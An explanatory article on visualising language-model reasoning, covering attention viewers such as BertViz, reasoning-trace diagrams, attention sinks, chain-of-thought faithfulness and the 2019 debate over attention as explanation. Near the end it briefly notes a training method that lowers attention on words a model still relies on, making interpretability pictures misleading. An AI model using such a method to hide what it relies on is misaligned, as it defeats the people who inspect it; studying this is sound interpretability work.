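# Tools for visualising how language models reason: attention viewers and reasoning-flow diagrams

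## What there is to see: the network's computation, the written reasoning, and pictures of each

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question in small pieces, and many recent models write out pages of working first. The tools researchers have built to visualise this process fall roughly into two groups. One group plots numbers from inside the network, for instance as lines showing how strongly the model draws on one word when processing another. The other redraws the model's written working as a chain, a tree or a timeline. The makers of both kinds present them as a way to see how a model reasons.

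A school arithmetic problem makes a convenient test case. Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell altogether? Half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). According to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the standard solutions take between two and eight calculations, so this problem, with two, is among the easiest. It is also in the public training set, so a current model may well have been trained on both the problem and its answer. A model that writes 72 may therefore have worked the number out or memorised it.

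### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, the standard network design according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all use it (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

A transformer works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. In one model's full answer to the clips problem, printed in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the name Natalia takes three tokens ("N", "atal", "ia") and the number 48 takes two ("4" and "8"). A picture that draws lines between tokens therefore has no single point for 48. A model chooses its tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) lists a vocabulary of 200,058 tokens for Inkling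 2 Mini, an open model released in November 2026.

For each token position the network holds a long list of numbers, its internal state. The state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the internal state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention part of the layer contributes, and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward part contributes. The feed-forward part transforms each position's state separately. Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another, which is why so many pictures are pictures of attention.

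Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head computes an attention weight for that position and every earlier one, but not for later ones. The weights are numbers from 0 to 1 that add up to 1, and the head mixes information from those positions in those proportions. At the word "half" in the clips problem, for example, one head might put most of its weight on the two digits of 48, while another might put nearly all of its weight on the previous word.

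Even modest models produce a large amount of data to display. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each internal state. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers but runs the middle 12 three times, for a total of 48 layer applications per token. Each application has 24 heads, so a complete set of attention tables for a single passage would contain 1,152 tables. Any attention picture that fits on a screen can show only some of these tables or a summary of them.

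After the last layer, the network converts the internal state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Suppose the text ends in "The total is", the answer is 72 and the model gives each digit its own token. One pass produces the 7 and the next produces the 2. To calculate the sum, the network must account for the carry from 8 + 4 before it produces the 7, when the 2 has not yet been written. Kasner and Dušek (2026) built *AnimatedLLM*, a teaching website, to show people without a technical background this loop and the candidates for each next token.

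### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Each pass runs through the same stack of layers, however hard the question is. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as a kind of search in which the next step, and when to stop, depend on what earlier steps found. A single pass cannot carry out such a search when the number of steps has to grow with the problem, because its depth is fixed. Writing gets round this limit because once the model has written "24", every later pass can use that number. In an idealised setting cited in the paper, a transformer that may write *t* tokens can reproduce any *t*-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer.

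A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes in ordinary language before its answer. At first users had to elicit these steps, for example by putting a few worked solutions before the question. Developers then began to train models, called reasoning models, to write long chains unprompted. The full chain from one run is a reasoning trace. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), whose tool *ReTrace* draws such traces, describe a reasoning model as one that "thinks out loud" and puts part of its computation into words.

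Traces are long. Zhao and colleagues found that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, wrote an average of 2,533 tokens per GSM8K problem and 17,418 per problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. People make reasoning-flow diagrams because few readers will get through 17,000 tokens. In these diagrams, boxes are steps of a trace, and their links or order show how the steps follow one another.

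The clips trace that Zhao and colleagues print comes from a small model in the same DeepSeek-R1 family. The model restates the problem and writes that it will go step by step. It takes the sale to 48 friends to mean 48 clips, which the wording implies but does not state. It halves 48 to get 24, writes that the two months now need adding, and adds them in parts (40 + 20 = 60, 8 + 4 = 12) to get 72. It then writes "Wait, let me double-check" and repeats the same two sums. It checks again by another route, 48 × 1.5 = 72, then recaps and gives the answer.

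The second check contains a mistake. It multiplies by 1.5 on the grounds that Natalia sold 1.5 times as much in May as in April, but she sold half as much in May, and the total for both months is 1.5 times April's. The product is still correct, and the trace gives its match with the earlier 72 as a reason for more confidence. A reader who skims will see two successful checks. The stated reason cannot justify the 1.5, whatever led the model to write it.

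Zhao and colleagues retrained the 1.5B model on its own answers, keeping only those that were both correct and short. Its average GSM8K trace shrank from 2,533 tokens to 696, and accuracy went from 85.0 to 86.1 per cent. A model of this size can evidently do as well with far less text. But retraining changed the network, so the result doesn't show whether the double-check contributed to the answer in the run where it appeared.

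### Two families of pictures

*ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) divides the existing tools into "model behavior analysis" and "reasoning process illustration". Its examples of model behavior analysis are BertViz, an attention viewer, and Transformers Interpret, which colours the words of the input by how much each contributed to the output. The label is slightly odd for an attention viewer, which shows what happens inside the model, because "behaviour" usually refers to the output. The examples of reasoning process illustration are LangGraph, a framework for building applications out of language-model calls, and the general-purpose diagram programs Graphviz and Mermaid.

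Li and colleagues criticise both kinds of tool. They describe the tools that draw the network's insides as "limited to low-level model behaviors without showing higher-level reasoning characteristics". Among the tools that draw reasoning as a process, they say, LangGraph offers only basic flow charts and does not support a variety of reasoning methods, while Graphviz and Mermaid can draw any graph but have no features made for language models. They present their own tool, which draws a model's written steps as a graph, as the solution.

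Li and colleagues' complaint about diagram programs is that they lack features, while their complaint about attention viewers concerns what the pictures can show at all. They assert the second complaint in a sentence without testing it. They also do not ask in this comparison whether a diagram of written steps matches what the network did, a question that better features would not answer.

Felder and colleagues make nearly the same distinction a few months later, between "high-level, symbolic explanations and low-level, mechanistic ones", and cite the same two tools as examples of the mechanistic kind. They object that such tools do not help a person follow the argument in a trace. They also say explicitly that they make no claim with ReTrace about how accurately a trace represents the underlying processes.

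Other surveys classify the tools differently. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) sorts visualisations of model text by form, into graph-based, text-centric, heat-map, spatial and multi-view. *DECODE* (2026) covers only tools that draw internals, and lists attention alongside the flow of information across layers and the activity of single neurons. Some pictures belong to both families. Zhao and colleagues shade every token of the clips trace by how much the original and retrained models differ in their predictions of what comes next, so the picture combines numbers from two networks with written reasoning. The division into two families is still useful because it groups pictures by what they are made from, either numbers inside the network or text. This also affects which models a tool can work with. Drawing attention weights requires access to the network's internals, whereas ReasonGraph needs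 only the text a provider returns, and so works with more than fifty models.

### The computation, the text and the diagram

Behind any picture of "the model's reasoning" there are up to three separate things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The computation consists of all the internal states, attention weights and other numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. The text is the written reasoning that this computation produces. There may also be a diagram, which a program or a second language model makes by cutting the text into steps, naming them and linking them. In the clips example, the computation includes whatever happened across the layers before the model wrote "24". The text is the sentence saying that 48 divided by 2 is 24. The diagram might be a box reading "Calculate May sales: 24", with an arrow to a box reading "Add both months".

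Errors can arise between the computation and the text, or between the text and the diagram. A diagram might reduce the passage about 1.5 to a box labelled "Verified by second method", which misrepresents the text by leaving out the false premise. Or the diagram might match the text exactly even though the network reached 72 in a way the text never mentions. A trace or picture is called faithful if it reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A diagram can be faithful to the computation only if the text is, and a neat layout is not evidence that either one is faithful.

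Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning is in its written text or its internal computation. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) considers three things that might carry the reasoning: the written chain, the path of internal states, and extra computation regardless of what the words mean. Wang takes the third seriously because, on some tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the benefit of a written chain. Wang concludes that the evidence favours internal states as the default, with exceptions where a task forces the answer to pass through the written steps, but acknowledges that few studies separate the three cleanly, since asking for a chain of thought changes both the words and the amount of computation.

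Nwadike and colleagues favour the written reasoning because an observer can inspect and check written steps, which is hard to do with internal states. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Nwadike and colleagues also say an evaluation should test both whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful. Testing faithfulness would be pointless if a trace could be trusted on sight.

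### What "higher-level reasoning" covers

Li and colleagues do not define the higher-level reasoning that they find missing from attention viewers. A workable definition includes plans, sub-goals, intermediate results, backtracking and checking. The clips trace has all of these except backtracking. The plan is to find each month's sales and add them, finding May's sales is a sub-goal, 24 is an intermediate result, and there are two checks. "Wait" often marks a change of course in such traces, but here the model does not abandon anything after it.

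*ReasoningLens* (2026), another tool for drawing traces, uses a narrower meaning of higher-level reasoning. It separates strategic moves, which steer the search for a solution, from the execution of known procedures, and halving 48 would count as execution. The broader meaning is better for comparing the two families, because intermediate results are the part of higher-level reasoning that is easiest to look for in both the text and the network.

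Someone looking at the model's answer of 72, with or without a picture, might want to know several things:

- Which words of the question did the answer depend on? One would expect "48" and "half" to matter and "Natalia" not to. This is a question about the computation, although anyone can start on it by changing a word and running the model again.
- Did the network compute 24 first? When the trace contains "24" before "72", the text plainly did. The harder case is a model that answers at once, or one that may have had 72 in hand before it wrote any working. Looking inside is no quick fix, since Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, shows that a number which seems to be a computed result in the internal states may be only a trace of the inputs.
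- Did the double-check matter? It would have mattered if a wrong sum had led the model to correct itself, or if removing the check made 72 less likely. A box labelled "Verification" is compatible with either answer.
- Does the diagram match the trace? Anyone with both in front of them can check this one by reading, at the cost of the time the diagram was meant to save.

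## Drawing attention with BertViz

Li and colleagues give BertViz, an attention viewer, as an example of a tool limited to low-level behaviour. It draws attention weights, so reading its pictures takes some knowledge of how an attention head computes those weights.

### From scores to weights

For each token position, a head computes three short vectors from the internal state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the key of every position it can see, by multiplying the two vectors element by element and adding up the products. It then scales the results, turns them into weights and uses the weights to average the values. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, write the whole operation as

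$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights for each position are positive and add up to 1.

A head at the third token of a text can attend to three positions, including its own. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, queries and keys have 64 elements, so the divisor is 8. If the raw products are 16, 8 and 0, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights depend only on the gaps between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same result. Even the lowest score gets 9 per cent, because softmax never gives exactly zero to a position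 the head can attend to.

The head then multiplies each value by its weight, and the values can differ greatly in size. Suppose the value at the position with weight 0.67 has length 0.1, and the value at the position with weight 0.24 has length 2. The contributions have lengths of about 0.07 and 0.5, so the position with the smaller weight contributes about seven times as much. BertViz would still give that position the thinner line, because it draws the weights and leaves out the values.

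### What the user has to load

*Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz as an extension of a viewer that Llion Jones built in 2017. BertViz runs in a notebook, a document where the user executes Python code piece by piece. According to a June 2026 copy of the project's documentation in Gitpedia's *BertViz*, the latest release is version 1.4.1 and the tool works with most models in the format used by Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

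The user loads a model and its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), sets the option `output_attentions=True`, and runs a text through the model. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the model returns a block of numbers for each layer, containing one table per head, with one row and one column per token. The user passes these tables and the list of tokens to BertViz, which draws them. BertViz also works with models from outside Hugging Face if their tables have the same layout.

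All this requires a model whose learned parameters can be downloaded, because the providers of closed models such as Claude return only text. A provider can still look inside its own model. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer viewer that Anthropic built and used on Claude Haiku 3.5. An online demo lets outsiders browse a selection of that model's heads and every head in Google's open Gemma 3 1B.

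An open model may also fail to return its tables. The basic attention code builds each table in full and uses a lot of memory to do so. As Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains, faster code rearranges the same computation, for example into small blocks, and may never build a full table. Hugging Face's default, SDPA, is one of the fast versions. According to a 2024 copy of its documentation on GitLink, asking SDPA for attention tables triggers a warning and a switch to the slower code, but a GitHub bug report about a speech program quotes an error instead. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the basic code and should avoid the problem, though that code is slower and uses more memory.

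Work on BertViz has been slow. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as August 2023. RepoPi's *jessevig bertviz* dates the latest one to 8 January 2026. The documentation's worked examples still use models from around 2019, such as BERT, GPT-2 and BART. This hardly matters for two of the tool's three views, because they accept any table in the right format.

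### The head, model and neuron views

The head view shows the text twice, in two columns, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to. Colour identifies the head, and thickness shows the attention weight. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. For the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", Vig shows one GPT-2 head in which every word's line goes to the word before it. Another head spreads its weight fairly evenly over all the preceding words except the first.

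Vig also uses this view to look for gender bias in GPT-2. The model continued a story about a doctor and a nurse as though "She" were the nurse and "He" the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" while "He" attended more to "doctor", and Vig suggests that this head may be a source of the bias. The attention pattern is consistent with the output, but Vig did not alter the head to see whether the continuation changed. Tests of that kind are needed to show whether attention explains an answer.

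The model view shows all the heads at once, as a grid of thumbnails with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Clicking a thumbnail enlarges it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a full grid has 144 thumbnails. The grid printed in Vig's paper shows only 36, because it leaves out half the layers and half the heads in each.

The neuron view shows how one token's attention weights are calculated. It displays the query, each key, their element-by-element products, the sums of those products and the result of softmax. Blue marks positive numbers and orange negative ones. Vig applies it to the GPT-2 head that spreads its weight over preceding words, with less weight on more distant ones. The query vectors are nearly the same for every token but the first, so the decline with distance depends little on what the words are. A few of the 64 elements seem to produce most of it.

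According to *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), the head and model views show what patterns a model forms, and the neuron view shows how it forms them. The neuron view works only with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. It needs the queries and keys, which Hugging Face models do not normally return, and the project has modified the code of only those three models to return them. BertViz therefore has no view that shows why a line is thick for a current model.

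### Patterns that recur

The same few shapes appear in drawings of many models. Papers often include heat maps as well as line drawings. In a heat map, each row is a token, each column is a token it can attend to, and a stronger colour means a larger attention weight.

| Pattern | What each token draws on | In BertViz's head view | In a heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Itself | Level lines | The main diagonal |
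| Previous token | The token before it | Parallel lines, each rising one row | A line just below the diagonal |
| First token | The start of the text | A fan closing on the top of the right column | A stripe down the left edge |
| Aggregation | One earlier word that many later tokens share | A fan closing on that word | A stripe running down from that word's place on the diagonal |
| Copying | The matching word in an earlier passage | A bundle of slanting parallel lines | Short diagonal streaks away from the main diagonal |

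In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) find three of these shapes in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, as it solves logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives numbered rules such as "If something is round then it is red" and asks whether, say, Gary is red. The model follows the semi-formal notation of two solved puzzles in the prompt, adding each new conclusion to a running list of facts. In the last layer, head 28 has the self pattern, mostly at informative words such as "Gary" and "round". In head 8, many later tokens attend to a conclusion the model has just written. Head 22 shows short diagonal streaks where the model repeats "Gary is round" in its list of facts.

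Nguyen and colleagues call these anchor, aggregation and copy heads. They interpret the shapes in the data as signs that the heads respectively retain premises, help match conclusions with rules, and copy conclusions into the list. A copying pattern is unsurprising because the notation makes the model repeat each conclusion word for word. They also adjusted the attention scores in the anchor and copy heads so that each rule's number drew more on the rule's text. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on the puzzles rose from 79.67 to 82.50 per cent. But accuracy also rose when they adjusted all the heads, so the gain is weak evidence that the labels are right.

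To sort the heads automatically, they mark every weight above a threshold (0.04 by default) and measure how often marked cells have marked neighbours in a given direction. The printed formula for the "vertical" score compares neighbouring columns in the same row, which is a horizontal run on the paper's own axes, so anyone reusing the method should check the code first.

Induction is closely related to copying. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the clips trace, once the model has written the "N" of a repeated "Natalia", an induction head would attend to the "atal" that followed the earlier "N", which helps the model continue correctly. Luger and colleagues found looser versions in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a poem, one head at "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream", matching the sound rather than the exact word.

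A head may also behave differently from one text to the next. Luger and colleagues describe an early-layer head that other researchers had studied for its role in working out the width of a line of text. It also links the two tokens of a year (1776 becomes "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words. Among years, it responds strongly only to those from 1000 to 1986. They found this limit by trying each year in turn, after attention patterns and a closer analysis of individual examples had failed to reveal it. A label based on one passage, or on one kind of puzzle, could easily miss two of this head's three uses.

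### Attention sinks

The pattern users will see most often is heavy attention to the first token, and it has little to do with the content of the text. Vig noticed that many GPT-2 heads put all their weight on the first token, and called this null attention. It is now usually called an attention sink. The first token is often a marker for the beginning of the text, with no meaning of its own.

Vig guessed that a head falls back on this pattern when what it responds to is absent. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token is useful, so the weight has to go somewhere. The first token suits this purpose because, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, every later position can attend to it, while it can attend to no other token and so takes in nothing from the rest of the text.

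In a 15-billion-parameter model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7 per cent of attention on average across the layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report 80 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, both as the share of attention that goes to the first token in a typical prompt and as the share of heads that form strong sinks. These are different quantities. A head counts as a strong sink if it gives the first token an average weight of at least 0.3, so 80 per cent of heads could qualify even if the first token received only 24 per cent of all attention.

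Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information mixes between tokens. They changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the internal states when they removed the start marker. They also examined a first-layer head that puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. The marker's value vector was the smallest in the text and the apostrophe's was the largest. A thick line to the marker therefore means that the head adds almost nothing, much like the 0.67 in the worked example.

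The sink is still necessary, though. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a model processing a continuous stream of text breaks down if the program drops the first few tokens from memory.

Some designs reduce the effect, so pictures of different models are not directly comparable. Qiu and colleagues added a gate, a learned control that can turn down a head's output, and the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss gives each head a learned sink that belongs to no token, so the weights on the actual tokens add up to less than 1. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the same device. The learned sink took over much of the weight in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the learned sink out of the final model.

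A user who wants to see the rest of the pattern can hide the first token. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 is riskier, because it can make an almost inactive head look active. If the first token has 83 per cent of the weight, for example, every other line becomes nearly six times as heavy.

### A long trace in 1,152 maps

Vig's examples are only one or two sentences long. In GPT-2 small, a ten-token sentence gives 55 weights per head and 7,920 in all, which a patient person could look through. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 maps for any text (by coincidence the same number as Inkling 2 Mini). In a text of $n$ tokens, each position has a weight for itself and every earlier position, so one map holds

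$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

weights. A trace of 15,000 tokens is shorter than the average that Zhao and colleagues measured on competition problems, and it gives about 112.5 million weights per map and 130 billion altogether. The tables that Hugging Face models return are full squares, including the empty half for later tokens. At two bytes a number they would take up 518 gigabytes. To give each cell of one map its own pixel would take 27 high-resolution (4K) screens.

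According to its documentation, BertViz is meant for shorter inputs and may run slowly or, on Google's Colab service, disconnect when the text is long. The documentation recommends displaying only certain layers, and in the model view the user can also choose heads. Users have to make some selection like this, but they then need a reason to choose layer 20 over layer 5. HeadVis shows all heads on a scatter plot by measures such as how strongly each performs induction, which helps people who already know what pattern they are looking for.

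Another way to filter is to drop small weights. Because the weights for each position add up to 1, at most 24 of them can exceed Nguyen and colleagues' threshold of 0.04. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 15,000 tokens gives each about 0.00007, so it would not appear in the picture even though it may be collecting information from the whole trace.

Averaging the heads in each layer cuts 1,152 maps to 36, but it can hide a head that attends to a token the others ignore. Suppose one of the 32 heads in a layer puts 0.9 of its weight on the "48" of the clips problem, and the other 31 put 0.8 on the first token and nothing on "48". In the average, the first token gets 0.78 and "48" gets 0.03, which is below the threshold.

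Results on small DeepSeek-R1 models may show the same effect. *CRISP* (2026) maps attention layer by layer in the 1.5B and 7B versions. While the models write the final answer, attention to the reasoning steps fades in the deeper layers, but attention to the marker that closes the reasoning stays high. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) finds individual heads in the middle layers of models from the same family whose attention moves along the reasoning text as the answer progresses, producing a sloping line in the heat map. These findings can both be true if a minority of heads follow the reasoning. *CRISP* interprets the closing marker as an anchor for the meaning of what came before, but a map of attention weights alone could not distinguish such an anchor from a sink.

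Grouping merges neighbouring tokens into blocks, phrases or whole sentences. Nguyen and colleagues group tokens in fives along both axes of their heat maps. For 15,000 tokens, this would still leave 4.5 million cells per map, far too many to inspect. Grouping also blurs the basic patterns. In a previous-token head, four out of five links fall within a block, where they look the same as links from a token to itself.

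Adding up attention weights over larger groups of tokens introduces a length bias, because a long passage collects more weight than a short one just by being longer. *From Reasoning to Answer* gives an example from the 8B Llama version, where head 22 of layer 0 seemed to draw heavily on the reasoning. In fact, heads of this sort spread their weight almost evenly over punctuation and prepositions, and the reasoning was the longest part of the text. Taking the mean per token removes this bias but dilutes the weight of a single important word in a long sentence. Researchers who average attention over sentences to find influential steps face the same choice.

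Earlier attention viewers had less to display. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Computer Interaction and Visualization in Natural Language Generation Models*, list several, including Dodrio, which combines attention with a sentence's grammatical structure. DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, designed a viewer for BERT models that classify text, for instance by judging whether a sentence answers a question. They put the position that produces the classification at the centre of a circle and drew each layer as a ring around it. The program works backwards from the last layer, moving outwards through the rings, and keeps only the words with high attention, then the words those draw on, and so on. One diagram is enough for a classifier because it makes one prediction per text, but a reasoning model makes a new prediction for every token, so a 15,000-token trace would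 need 15,000 diagrams.

### What the lines stand for

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes an attention map as showing "where a self-attention head reads from" as it updates each position. BertViz shows this accurately because it draws the attention weights the head used. For example, if a model has written "48 + 24 =" and is about to produce 72, thick lines from a head at that point to the digits of 48 and 24 show that it is taking in information from those positions. The addition would happen as the network processes the values, in its feed-forward parts and over several layers, and BertViz draws none of that processing.

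If the model answers at once, without writing any steps, it may still compute 24 on the way, but the picture has no label for it because every label in the two columns is a token of the text. The picture also has no label for the plan to find each month's sales and add them, or for the sub-goal of finding May's. If the model has a plan, it may lie in the internal states or in the combined activity of many heads, and adding more heads to the picture will not label it. A person has to supply the label, as Nguyen and colleagues did with "anchor" and "aggregation".

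The labels can also mislead about what a head takes from a position. After the first layer, the internal state at a token may include information from earlier tokens. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had carried information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of that "a", and the later head was responding to a country that did not fit. When they replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, the weight fell to 0.08. In the clips problem, the position of "altogether" could likewise hold the 24, and its label would not show this.

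## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the answer

A reader who sees a thick line running to "48" will probably conclude that the answer depended on 48. In 2019 several researchers tested conclusions like this and started a debate about whether attention weights explain anything. They used small text classifiers, but their tests apply to any picture that ranks words by importance, whether or not the ranking comes from attention.

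### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and builds a state for each word. A single attention layer gives each word a weight and takes the weighted average of the states, and the classifier decides from the resulting vector. It is easy to colour each word of a film review by its weight, and many papers had presented the brightest words as the reason for the decision.

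Jain and Wallace argued that if those papers were right, attention weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different decisions. To test the first prediction, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient (how quickly the output changes as a word's input changes) and by leave-one-out (how much the output changes when the word is missing), then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews from IMDb, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the leave-one-out figures were only 0.05 and 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

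"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether different attention weights lead to different decisions by overwriting those weights and leaving the rest of the network alone. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the output, even when one word had held most of the attention. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but the search found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output. Hospital notes of patients with diabetes were an exception. They tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

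Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. For 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. For about 8 to 12 per cent, removing the highest weight changed it but removing the random one did not. The reverse was rarer. The highest weight is therefore a better guide than a random one to which input matters, though the decision usually stays the same without it. One reason is that a text may repeat the relevant information, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences.

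Serrano and Smith also removed items one after another, in order of either attention or gradient, until the decision changed. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better.

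Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the overwritten weights. A network computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many different weightings give the same yes-or-no answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter regarded attention as *an* explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not refute it.

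They also tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. On one set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that accounts for both false alarms and misses) only from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needs its attention weights there, so shuffling them proves little. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered F1 more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

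Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete rival models to copy the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the rivals' weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. To test whether the rival weights were as useful as the original ones, Wiegreffe and Pinter used them in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table gives this network's F1 scores with different sets of weights.

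| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From a rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they hold real information about which words matter for the task. The rival weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. But a word can be useful for the task even if this model didn't rely on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this when they distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a person, from faithful ones. They conclude that anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention should hesitate,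 because rival models exist.

A developer can make attention misleading on purpose. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) describes a training method that lowers the attention weight on chosen words while the model still relies on them.

### What carries over to large language models

The numbers from 2019 don't transfer to current language models, because those classifiers had one attention layer just before the decision, while a current model has hundreds of heads with further processing between them. But the cause Jain and Wallace suspected is present in both. Each state could contain information from any word, but was labelled with just one in the picture. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a network that handles each word separately, agreement with gradients on the IMDb reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith's results support the same explanation. A transformer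 mixes information between positions at every layer, so if anything the problem should be worse.

Recent experiments also show that the most attended inputs are not always the most influential. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a problem in number theory, with inputs numbered 2, 3, 4 and so on. Changing the internal state at position 31 had the largest effect on the output, yet that position received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two most attended but was not among the ten most influential. The attention weights did correctly show that prime-numbered positions matter as a group.

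In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a language model was told not to use a certain word but sometimes used it anyway. At the point of decision, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, while "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These figures are too similar to predict which runs would fail, but they are averages over many heads and could hide one head that behaves differently.

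In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) directly raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. This increased the average weight on nearby tokens of these kinds by 16 to 24 per cent, but GPT-2 and a small Llama model predicted text no better or worse. The evidence is fairly weak, because even the 24 per cent increase, from 0.0112 to 0.0139, is small in absolute terms, and they did not confirm that attention had shifted at the longer distances where they measured the effect.

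### Weight, length and direction

This happens partly because value vectors differ in length, as the previous section showed. The three tokens in that section's worked example have attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their value vectors have lengths of 0.05, 2 and 1, they contribute about 0.03, 0.49 and 0.09, so the token with the most attention contributes least.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed drawing these products instead of the weights. They write a head's output at position $i$ as

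$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector there, after the head's last matrix has put it in the form that the head adds to the internal state. Norm-weighted attention is the length of each term, $\lVert \alpha_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$. Because BertViz's head and model views accept any table in the right layout, a user can compute these lengths, rescale each row to add up to 1, and draw them in the usual way.

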